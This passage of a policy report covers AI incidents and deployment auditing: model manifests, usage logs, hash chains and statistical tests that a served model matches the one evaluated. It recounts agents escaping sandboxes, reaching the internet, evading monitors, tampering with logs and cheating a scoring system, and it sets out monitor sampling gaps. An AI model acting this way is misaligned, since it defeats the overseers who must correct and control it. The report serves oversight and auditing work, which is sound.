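A similar mistake affected OpenAI's models at Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers. Irregular asked the models to find hidden information inside a simulated network and told them they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and they did. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model attacked the real one, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular told OpenAI about the incident on July 29.

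The model at Irregular did roughly what the testers had asked, and better alignment might not have prevented the attack. Before each test, somebody has to try to reach the internet from inside the environment and confirm that the attempt fails. This check takes very little effort and doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Developers could require it in their contracts with outside testers and ask for the result before handing over a version with reduced safeguards.

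### OpenAI's September training run

On September 20, an internal research model still in training at OpenAI was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog post. It found a gap in the network's filtering and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help, so the network was again the boundary that failed. The damage was small. The model failed to identify the person and asked for more information, as Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports.

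OpenAI's monitors flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, a big improvement on the slow response in the summer. But the run continued for about two and a half more hours. Staff had expected it to stop automatically, and its failure to do so caused confusion. If this alert was in the most serious category, OpenAI missed its own 30-minute limit by about two hours, only a month after announcing it.

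OpenAI paused its frontier training for 11 days and added two independent layers of blocks, either of which would have prevented this access. IT之家 explains that Control Room can now stop a research job even if the job has no working shutdown of its own.

### OpenAI's rebuilt research environment

Almost everything known about OpenAI's new research environment comes from OpenAI. The company says its frontier training runs now use stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. Overlapping layers surround each run: sandboxes with limited permissions, virtual machines (simulated computers that share real hardware), and network and cloud boundaries. The separation has more layers than before, but it is still logical rather than physical because OpenAI keeps the connections it needs to operate.

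Before restarting training on October 1, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out. Its researchers gave the agents code and hints, which made it a harder test of the defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also communicated across boundaries that should have isolated them. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the exercise also helped other companies.

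Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. This fairly modest claim does not rule out a route that takes real effort to exploit, or one that the monitors would notice. OpenAI also accepts that future models may find new gaps.

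When OpenAI replayed the July incident to test its new monitoring system, the system alerted security staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they would have broken into Hugging Face, according to The Tribune. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, notes that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors, so the replay was probably easier to detect than a new kind of attack would be. The September alert is better evidence because it wasn't staged.

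To save computing power, the monitoring starts with lightweight detectors that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. Anything suspicious goes to AI reviewers, which read the conversation and then investigate further. Diario TI reports that OpenAI also sends the reviewers a random 5% of the activity that the detectors don't flag, because it is still studying whether the detectors recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. This helps guard against blind spots, but a single brief event that the detectors miss would still have only about a 1 in 20 chance of reaching a reviewer this way.

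In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses in these systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the well-known incidents were only some of the failures.

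OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September incident, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It describes a full safety case as something to work towards, because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. The Vanguard USA reports that in October Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet.

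OpenAI's offline rule applies to training, so employees can still connect a model to the internet once they start using it for practical work.

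## Keeping records that tie an evaluation to the model in use

An auditor can't go back and watch what a company's servers were running months earlier, so the audit depends on two kinds of record. Deployment records show which configuration the evaluators tested and which one the servers ran on a given day. Usage records show who used which configuration, and for what. If both use the same identifier for each configuration, the auditor can match each use with the evaluation that should have cleared it.

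### Why a model name is not enough

Many of the model names that customers use are aliases, so the developer can change the model behind them. Abraham and Bucknall traced DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A business that tested the first release and never changed the name in its software would have been running a model it had never tested.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, describe two cases in which people couldn't tell which version of a model a name referred to. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually eager to agree with its users, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model had the same name throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier couldn't know whether their results still applied. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could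 generate sexualised images of minors. Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic responded, but it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem.

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem in Git, a system for tracking changes to software. A Git branch is a name that moves to the newest version. A tag should stay on one version, although someone can move it. A commit identifier always refers to the same content because Git calculates it from that content. A model alias works much like a branch. A dated snapshot name is closer to a tag, since it stays fixed only if the developer keeps it pointing to the same model.

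### Stable references and bound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis define these ideas formally. A resolution *r* takes an identifier *i*, such as a model name, to a configuration *s*, or to nothing (⊥) if the identifier no longer works. The context *C* covers the situations in which people want to rely on the identifier, such as a period, a region or a group of users. The identifier is a stable reference over that context if there is one *s* for which:

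*r(i; c) = s* for every observation *c* in *C*

A safety claim about the system is bound if its identifier is stable over the context in which people will use the claim, and if the identifier leads to an actual configuration:

*stable(r, i, C)* and *r(i) ≠ ⊥*

Suppose the company behind Heron 2 reports in March that the model refuses 96% of dangerous requests. In May, the company replaces the biology filter for European customers but keeps the name. For a European customer who reads the report in June, the claim is unbound. It may still be accurate about the configuration the evaluators tested, but the name now refers to a different configuration in Europe. The claim is still bound for American customers, provided nothing has changed for them.

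According to Ristea and Mavroudis, an auditor with an unbound claim has two poor options: repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or treat every interaction as possibly involving an uncertified system.

Under the definition, a stable reference must lead to the same configuration every time, and Ristea and Mavroudis count hardware and serving software as part of the configuration. But they call a reference unstable when it leads to "materially different" configurations. Replacing a broken chip changes the configuration but probably doesn't make it materially different, so a company still needs re-evaluation triggers to decide which changes matter.

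### Building a deployment manifest

A deployment manifest lists each part of a configuration and its cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The string is always the same for a given file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. With a good hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

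The company hashes each part, joins the hashes in a fixed order and hashes the result:

*M = H(H(weights) ‖ H(prompt) ‖ H(filters) ‖ H(tools) ‖ H(settings) ‖ H(routing))*

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins strings end to end. The result, *M*, identifies the whole configuration. Evaluators calculate *M* before they start testing and cite it in their report next to the use they have cleared. Whenever the company's servers load a configuration, they recalculate *M* and check it against the list of cleared identifiers. They also add *M* to the record of every request.

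Some parts need care:

| Part | What to hash | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every weight file, in a fixed order | Treating a compressed copy as the same model |
| System prompt | The template, before software fills in details such as the date | Hashing the finished prompt, which gives a new identifier every day |
| Safety filters | The filter's own weights and the score at which it blocks a request | Recording only the filter's name |
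| Tools | Code, version and permissions | Assuming that this fixes what a live website will return |
| Inference settings | Limits on reasoning, randomness and answer length | Leaving out default values |
| Routing | The rules and the identifiers of every model they can choose | Recording only the main model |

Compressed copies are common because they are cheaper to run. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq, another host of the model, did not. A manifest would show whether the two hosts were running identical files.

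Claude Opus 4.8 answers some of the requests sent to Claude Fable 5. For products that route requests this way, the record of each request should contain both the product's name and the identifier of the configuration that produced the answer.

Publishing the hash of a weight file doesn't reveal the weights, but publishing hashes of shorter parts of the system, such as individual settings, is riskier. If a setting has only twenty possible values, an outsider can hash all twenty and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the setting before hashing it and sharing that string only with the auditor.

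Replicate, another hosting company, already does part of this. Abraham and Bucknall report that it identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash and later return to the same version. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent system at any other provider or host, but Replicate's example is evidence that fixed identifiers are practical.

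### When only the system prompt changes

Heron 2 Service, the version trained to be more obliging to customers, failed its check because it refused far fewer dangerous requests. Suppose the company returns to the evaluated weights and adds one sentence to the system prompt asking the model to be warm and patient. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Part | Evaluated configuration | New configuration |
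|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| System prompt | 41fa | d803 |
| Safety filters | 96b2 | 96b2 |
| Tools | e07d | e07d |
| Inference settings | 2a58 | 2a58 |
| Routing | b3c4 | b3c4 |
| Combined identifier *M* | 5f19 | 80ae |

No evaluation report cites 80ae, the new configuration's identifier, so the servers do not offer that configuration to customers. The company then runs its fixed set of 500 dangerous requests. The model refuses 477 of them, or 95.4%, compared with 96% before. It refuses 48 of the 50 biology requests, one fewer than before. Both drops are within the company's limits of 3 percentage points overall and 10 points in any subject. The safety team approves the new configuration for the same use as before in a one-page supplement that cites both identifiers, names the part that changed and gives the new results.

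An auditor can see from the two manifests that the weights are identical, so evidence about the model's underlying knowledge still applies. If the company had kept only the combined identifier, the auditor would know that something had changed but not what, while a hash of the weights alone would have shown no change.

The hashes don't show how much a change matters. Adding a stray space to the prompt changes *M* as completely as deleting an instruction never to help with weapons. Companies therefore need a quick way to clear the many harmless changes they should expect, or engineers will look for ways around the check.

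The manifest also comes from the developer. A server could report 5f19 while running something else, so outsiders need hardware attestation or behavioural tests. An assessor inside the company can check part of the manifest directly. ITPro reports that OpenAI agreed in November to give four outside organisations access to model checkpoints and source code where their evaluations need it. An assessor who has a checkpoint can hash it and compare the result with the manifest. This confirms which weights the assessor is examining, but customers may still be getting different ones.

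### The test of OpenAI's fingerprints

OpenAI's API returned a field called system_fingerprint with each answer. In its documentation, OpenAI described the field as identifying the backend configuration that handled the request, and it advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system had changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field could serve as a stable reference. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they collected 69,600 fingerprints from six model names, 11,600 for each. They sent requests in batches of 100, always with the same prompt and random seed, and with the randomness setting at zero. All requests came from one American account at a fixed internet address, so differences in the fingerprints had to come from OpenAI's side.

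| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

The four names with dates refer to snapshots, which customers choose because they want a version that doesn't change. Even the steadiest snapshot returned 37 different fingerprints in two months, and its most common fingerprint appeared in less than a fifth of its answers.

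The behaviour of the May 2024 snapshot did not necessarily change 37 times. OpenAI has never explained publicly exactly what the fingerprint covers, and a new value could reflect different hardware or an update to the serving software. The weights may never have changed. The study shows that the field is useless as an alarm, because it changes so often and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which changes are important.

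The fingerprints did contain some information. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of them with the August 2024 snapshot, 94% of that snapshot's total. This is consistent with OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to that snapshot at the time. The other two GPT-4o snapshots shared no fingerprints with any other model name.

OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API doesn't include it. A replacement should report its parts separately. If hardware and serving software had their own field, an auditor could largely ignore routine maintenance and still notice a new system prompt.

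### The Silent Updates scorecard

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall scored a wider range of companies, covering nine that offer their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosting services, including Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI. Developers can earn up to 37 points on 29 questions about topics such as version names, change notices, the retirement of old models and safety evaluations. Hosting services are scored on four separate criteria.

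The nine developers averaged 16.4 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points with 23, and Meta had the fewest with 8. Cohere scored 22 but came slightly ahead of OpenAI as a percentage, because two questions about consumer chatbots did not apply to it. Some individual answers are more revealing than the totals:

| Practice | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offer versioned or dated model names | 9 |
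| Publish numerical safety results | 7 |
| Document a fixed snapshot that customers can choose | 5 |
| Publish which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Name the exact snapshot that evaluators tested | 1 |
| Let an outsider trace an API answer to the evaluation of that snapshot | 0 |
| Tie the usage policy to a particular version | 0 |

GPT-5 is an example of published records that don't tie an evaluation to the model in use. OpenAI's system card reports safety scores for models it called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while its API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores, so customers can't tell whether the scores apply to the snapshot they are using.

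Anthropic came closest to a complete record linking evaluations to the model in use. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, it has documented model identifiers that each refer to one fixed snapshot, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that evaluators tested the final released snapshot. But some of the card's dangerous-capability figures are the highest results from several internal snapshots, some without safeguards. Reporting the highest result makes sense for estimating danger, but each figure should come with the identifier of the configuration that produced it.

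Hosting services can also break the link between an evaluation and the model in use. Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on the two services. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on April 20, 2026, while Bedrock planned to keep it until September 10, 143 days later. A developer's list of models in service can therefore omit models still in use elsewhere if it covers only the developer's own API.

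The scorecard uses only public evidence, such as documentation, terms of service and ordinary API responses, so a company with a low score may still keep good internal records. One person scored the companies, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score. The co-author did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree.

The average also depends on which questions Abraham and Bucknall included, and a company can gain points for giving customers long notice before retiring a model. Their finding that no developer has a complete chain is better supported, because they searched for counterexamples. But it depends partly on how strictly they applied the test. Under their scoring notes, an outsider must be able to connect a model in the API with a published evaluation, which Anthropic arguably allows for Opus 4.7. Their main analysis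 requires a way to verify that the API model is identical to the evaluated one, and no developer offers this.

Outsiders who want to run their own checks may also face legal obstacles. Six of the nine developers, including Cohere, the leader by percentage, have terms that ban benchmarking or restrict competing uses broadly enough to discourage it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith benchmarking for auditing, governance or academic research, which would do developers little harm if their published results are accurate.

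### Recording who used which version

A manifest shows what a version is, but an approved version can still be used by the wrong people or for the wrong work. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies three kinds of information that help investigators explain an incident involving an AI agent: logs of its activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools it used. It recommends that companies keep this material and give it to investigators on request.

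For separation, a usage record needs a few specific fields:

| Field | Example for Heron 2 Test |
|---|---|
| Time | June 3, 2:07 p.m. |
| User | Tester 8, or an agent's own identity and the person who started it |
| Configuration | The identifier *M* for Heron 2 Test |
| Purpose | The number of an approval for biology testing |
| Actions | Tools used, files opened and the location of the full transcript |

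Suppose the log for Heron 2 Test has 3,000 entries for June. The auditor compares the purpose and actions in each entry with the approved work and finds that 2,985 match. In the other 15, a tester cites the biology approval but opens the billing program's files. The tester had permission to use the model, so the auditor would find nothing wrong in an access list. From the log, the auditor can identify an unevaluated deployment, because the company cleared this version only for testing.

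Companies should log more than they review, because a reviewer can read a transcript after an incident only if the company kept it. The figures that companies publish usually describe how much they review, not how much they log. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that frontier training runs and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the lightweight first screening and go straight to an AI reviewer, which checks them at the end of each turn. OpenAI's 5% random sample therefore applies only to other traffic, and coverage is better where the risk is probably highest.

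OpenAI promises to monitor every internal deployment that uses tools, but beyond that it says only that it monitors "most" internal and external settings. Some uses of reduced-refusal variants may therefore go unmonitored, because someone who wants instructions for making a weapon can ask in a chat window without using tools. A company should log every use of a restricted version, with or without tools.

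The log also has to show whether an employee or an agent took each action. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found a possible way for Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. If the log recorded only the account, it could attribute an agent's action to an employee.

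### How long to keep logs, and what to leave out

The 30-day minimum that one company reported to the Future of Life Institute is too short for the incidents that companies have since disclosed. OpenAI's agents left their first message for one another 69 days before OpenAI connected their activity to the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had deleted all records after 30 days, investigators starting on July 20 would have found none from before June 20 and would have missed the first message and the agents' first access to the internet.

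Anthropic's contractor chats went without biology filters for eleven months, so even a six-month limit on keeping records would have erased much of the evidence. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 give companies a more natural minimum of roughly eighteen months, which covers the year under audit and the months it takes to finish the audit.

Keeping every conversation for that long would be risky, because transcripts can contain customers' personal data, and those from a reduced-refusal variant can contain weapons instructions. The company can keep the short entries (time, user, configuration, purpose) for the whole period and delete ordinary transcripts sooner. If it stores a hash of each transcript in the short entry, an auditor can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine. Transcripts from a restricted version should stay on the restricted side, with access rules at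 least as tight as those for the model.

Privacy is also a reason not to monitor some people at all. By February 2026, a small minority of Anthropic's employees had opted out of monitoring of their Claude Code use, some because they used Claude Code with customer data that the monitoring system couldn't yet protect properly. This is a legitimate reason, but it means that some people with access to sensitive customer data get less scrutiny when they work with the model. Anthropic's separate screening for misuse, such as bioweapons work, covered internal traffic "heavily but not universally".

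Each exception to logging should have its own entry with a name, a reason and an end date, so that an auditor knows where the log is incomplete. No one should have access to a reduced-refusal variant while exempt from logging. If customers' privacy prevents full logging, the company can still record which configuration ran and who started it, since neither requires reading the customer's data.

### Write-once storage

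OpenAI's models had a reason to interfere with their logs in July, because the logs showed that they had cheated on the test. Greenblatt (2026), writing for Redwood Research, reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to fool the scoring system. Autonomys' *The OpenAI Incident* reports that reviewers saw no sign that any of these attempts worked.

Some evidence was lost anyway. OpenAI's technical report, quoted by Autonomys, says that rebuilding the internal software service in early July cleared the agents' message board as a side effect. The agents later built a second board, which investigators were able to read. Autonomys sells permanent storage, so it has an interest in making the loss sound alarming, but it is right that a company shouldn't keep its only copy of the evidence on a system that someone may have to wipe.

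On September 29, 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers keep agents' transcripts in tamper-proof form, for example in write-once storage accounts. Write-once storage accepts new records but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones during a set period. The Indian Express reports that the recommendation is meant to make investigations reliable and prevent accidental edits. In August, the company had already said it was improving how it collects and monitors security logs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

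The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply when staff use a model for everyday work or when customers use it. The same storage would work for both uses, but it would matter most for internal use, where agents may have permission to change the company's own systems, possibly including the ones that hold its logs.

Good records also help developers test new monitors. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI could test its new monitors against the July attack only because it had recorded the activity and could replay it.

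Write-once storage makes it harder to delete personal data when a customer asks. The company can encrypt each customer's transcripts with a separate key and keep the key elsewhere. Destroying the key then makes the transcripts unreadable but leaves the short entry in place. The company has to protect the keys, because an agent or employee who destroys one has effectively deleted the evidence. Someone outside the teams whose work is recorded should control the storage account.

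### Hash chains and missing events

A hash chain lets an auditor check that nobody has altered a log since the company wrote it. The log begins with a fixed starting value, *h₀*. Each new entry, *eₙ*, then gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

*hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)*

Suppose a log has three entries: Tester 3 opens Heron 2 Test, Tester 8 copies its weights to a shared cluster, and Tester 3 closes the session. Tester 8 later edits the second entry to describe reading a summary of refusal rates instead. The new text gives a different *h₂* from the one in the log. Deleting the entry would also break the chain, because *h₃* depends on *h₂*.

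If Tester 8 can rewrite the whole log, they can recalculate *h₂* and *h₃* in a fraction of a second. The company therefore has to regularly send the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as the auditor. If the auditor receives *h₃* on Monday night, Tester 8 can't change any of the three entries on Tuesday without producing a final hash that differs from the auditor's copy. Tester 8 can still rewrite anything added after Monday night until the company sends the next hash, so the company may need to send one every hour for a restricted version.

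Now suppose that Tester 8 copied the weights through a maintenance account that the logging system didn't cover. The log would contain only two entries, for opening and closing the session:

*h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ open)*

*h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ close)*

Every hash matches, and the auditor's copy agrees with the company's. The chain is valid because nobody altered the log, but the system never recorded the most important event of the day. Numbering the entries wouldn't reveal the omission, since the system would number the two it recorded 1 and 2. A chain also can't correct an entry that was false when the system wrote it, such as one that names an employee instead of the agent using that employee's account.

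METR and Redwood found a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring that could have caused this kind of gap. If agents had used it to hide their actions, those actions would never have entered the monitoring records, and a hash chain over the records would still have passed every check.

The best way to find missing events is to compare the log with records from systems that work independently of it. If the servers for Heron 2 Test counted 1,240 requests in a week and the usage log contains 1,180, the company needs to explain the difference of 60. Storage systems can record who read the weight files, and network equipment can record how much data left each server. In Tester 8's case, a record of several terabytes leaving the restricted servers would be enough to start an investigation, even though the usage log looked complete.

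## Testing from outside whether the served model is the evaluated one

A company writes its own logs and manifests, so an outsider needs evidence from another source to check which model customers are getting. Researchers have developed five ways to collect it. The simplest needs only an ordinary account, while the strongest require the provider to change how it runs the model.

| Method | What the provider has to supply | What a match shows |
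|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Ordinary access | The service behaves like the evaluated version on the tested prompts |
| Comparing token probabilities | Access, plus figures for how likely each next word was | The same, but in much finer detail |
| Re-running logged requests | Logs, and the evaluated weights on a machine the auditor trusts | The sampled answers fit the evaluated version |
| Hardware attestation | Servers with special chips, and software that the auditor can check | Those servers loaded the evaluated configuration |
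| Cryptographic proof | A mathematical proof with each answer | That answer came from the evaluated weights |

### Comparing answers

When asked to pick a random number, a language model tends to choose some numbers more often than others, and these numbers differ between models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on these differences. It is designed for customers of relays, companies that resell access to other developers' models and could save money by secretly substituting a cheaper one.

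The auditor asks a trusted copy of the model five simple multiple-choice questions, 1,000 times each, and records how often it gives each answer. The auditor then asks the suspect service the same questions 50 times each. For each question, a standard statistic measures how far the two sets of answers differ:

*χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count*

The expected counts are what the auditor would see if both services behaved the same way. The auditor combines the five results into one p-value, which is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the services were the same. If the p-value is 5% or less, the auditor raises the alarm.

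The researchers tried this on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, substituting each model for each of the others. For each of the four models they examined in more detail, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests. Fifteen of every sixteen comparisons behind that figure were substitutions, so it mostly measures detection. The 5% threshold separately sets the intended rate of false alarms. For these four models, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the reusable reference answers cost at most $0.96. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, but the test works on current commercial ones.

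An earlier test compares whole passages. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected about ten answers per prompt from each source. They then counted how often two answers to the same prompt had the same text in the same position. If *A* is the average agreement between two answers, the distance between the reference model and the service is:

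*D = A(reference, reference) + A(service, service) − 2A(reference, service)*

*D* is close to zero when the two sources are the same. To judge whether it is larger than chance would explain, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the distance is at least as large.

In simulations, this test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compressing the model, so it typically missed nearly a quarter of them. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1. Some services differed more from Meta's published weights than a completely different model would have.

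Both tests need a trusted reference. Meta publishes Llama's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run a reference copy. Almost nobody outside OpenAI has the weights of GPT-6 Sol, so Miao and colleagues used OpenAI's own API as the reference, which works for checking a reseller but not OpenAI itself. To check a developer, someone has to collect reference answers from the evaluated configuration while they still have access to it. Outside testers could do this at the end of every evaluation for about a dollar.

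### How many prompts a refusal test needs

An auditor may care more about whether the model still refuses dangerous requests than about its favourite numbers. Suppose the evaluated version refuses 98% of a set of dangerous prompts and another version refuses 90%. The usual formula for the number of prompts to send to each system is:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here *p₁* is 0.98 and *p₂* is 0.90. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at 5% significance, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning the test misses a real difference one time in five. The formula gives about 135 prompts per system, and a slightly more cautious version gives 138, so 140 is a sensible round number.

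If the provider sends only 1% of requests to the other version, the service refuses 0.99 × 98% + 0.01 × 90% = 97.92% of the prompts. The auditor then has to detect a difference of 0.08 percentage points instead of 8, which requires a far larger sample.

| Share of requests going to the other version | Refusal rate the auditor sees | Prompts needed per system |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | About 140 |
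| 50% | 94% | About 375 |
| 10% | 97.2% | About 5,700 |
| 1% | 97.92% | About 490,000 |

These figures assume that the answers are independent, that both systems get prompts of the same difficulty, and that every request has the same chance of going to the other version. They also assume that the auditor has to measure the evaluated version's refusal rate with an equally large sample. If the auditor already knew that rate exactly, the figure in the last row would fall to about 243,000.

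An account sending 490,000 dangerous requests would probably be closed before long, which is a bigger problem than the cost. At the price per request that Miao and colleagues estimated for very short answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5, the requests would cost about $94, although refusals are longer and would cost more.

Better questions help, but they can still miss a relay that diverts only a small share of its requests. Miao and colleagues also used simulations based on stored answers to estimate what share of requests a relay sends elsewhere. With 2,500 requests, their typical error was below 2 percentage points. That is accurate enough to catch a relay that diverts a third of its traffic, but one that diverts 1% could easily go unnoticed.

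The assumption most likely to fail is that every prompt has an equal chance of reaching the wrong version. If a misconfigured account setting gives 1% of customers the wrong version all the time, an auditor with one account will probably never see that version, however many prompts they send. Spreading a few thousand prompts over many accounts, regions and subscription types would work better.

### Comparing token probabilities

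A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the server then picks one. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. These numbers give much more information about the model than the chosen token does.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token back. They repeat this, average the log probability of each token that appears, and do the same at a later date. Their measure of change is the average gap between the two sets of averages:

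*S = (1/k) Σ |earlier average − later average|*

The sum is over the *k* tokens that appeared in either set. As with whole passages, shuffling the readings between the two dates shows how large a gap would arise by chance.

The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Across all of them, the method scored an altered model higher than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for the test by Gao and colleagues. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, although every method had difficulty detecting LoRA, a lighter kind of fine-tuning. Sending one request an hour would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

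These tests are cheap enough to run continuously. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months, and found nine likely changes across 14 services at one provider, Fireworks. They can't tell from the measurements whether a provider changed the weights, the system prompt or only the hardware, so someone still has to ask the provider.

A changed system prompt usually shifts the probabilities, so monitoring like this would have been useful in 2025, when the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt on three occasions. According to Chauvin and colleagues, xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

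Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned these numbers. Providers have a legitimate reason to withhold them, because researchers have used them to work out details of a model's internal design. A developer could still give them to an auditor through a private account, as long as that account reaches the same servers that ordinary customers use.

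### Why an unchanged model sets off alarms

Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of the steps. Servers also process several customers' requests together in a batch, so the other requests can slightly alter the numbers for yours. Two identical requests may even go to different chips. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token the server picks when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

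Routine changes to settings cause larger shifts. A new system prompt, for example, is a real change but usually a harmless one. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and altered only settings such as the system prompt, randomness or required answer format. Minor changes set off the alarm up to 31% of the time with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Moderate changes, such as asking for lowercase answers, set it off at least 99% of the time with one DeepSeek model.

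Developers also roll out updates gradually, so an auditor in London may get a newer version than the one that supplied the reference answers in Virginia, even though both have passed their evaluations. Gao and colleagues had a similar problem, because providers can reasonably run Llama at either of two levels of numerical precision. They collected reference answers at both levels and flagged a service only if it differed from both. An auditor could do the same with every configuration the developer has cleared, but would then miss a few more real substitutions.

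An auditor who runs an independent test every hour at the 5% level should expect about 438 false alarms a year from a service that never changes. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 would reduce this to about one every eleven years, but the auditor would then need more samples to detect a small change. Before setting a threshold, the auditor should compare the evaluated version with itself at different times and in different regions to learn how much it normally varies. OpenAI's fingerprints kept changing even for dated snapshots, which suggests that the serving setup normally varies a lot.

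Auditors can also make the opposite mistake of missing a real change. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that methods for telling two models apart deliberately average out small variations, so they may not detect an unannounced update to a single model. Auditors checking separation have to guard against both mistakes, because a helpful-only variant and the released model may come from the same weights.

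### When the provider knows the questions

A provider that knows an auditor's questions could tune a different version of the model to give the expected answers, or recognise the questions and send them to the evaluated version while ordinary customers get another. In either case, the test would not detect the substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses several such strategies, including random substitution and benchmark evasion. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it concludes that software-only methods are unreliable against subtle substitutions.

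One proposal is to use two sets of questions. Anyone can use the public set to repeat the check, while the auditor keeps the other set private and changes it regularly. If the service matches the evaluated model on the public questions but not on the private ones, the provider may have adapted to the test. The private questions have to look like normal traffic and come from ordinary accounts.

This makes cheating harder but doesn't rule it out. Matching outputs are good evidence against an accident, such as a wrong routing rule, and accidents are probably more common than deception. If there is a serious chance that the provider is deceiving the auditor, the auditor needs a method that checks the computation itself.

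### Re-running a sample of logged requests

If the provider cooperates, an auditor can check individual answers. The provider logs each request with its settings, answer and random seed, the number that determines the server's random choices. Once the provider can no longer change the log, the auditor picks a sample of requests, reruns them on a trusted machine with the evaluated weights, and compares the answers.

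Fixing the seed makes this test much stricter than comparing models' typical outputs. Many models could produce a believable answer to a question, but the evaluated model should produce nearly the same one every time it runs with that seed. *DiFR* (2025) describes the result as "a near-deterministic process with far fewer degrees of freedom". Small hardware differences can still change the output, so the auditor has to tolerate an occasional mismatch.

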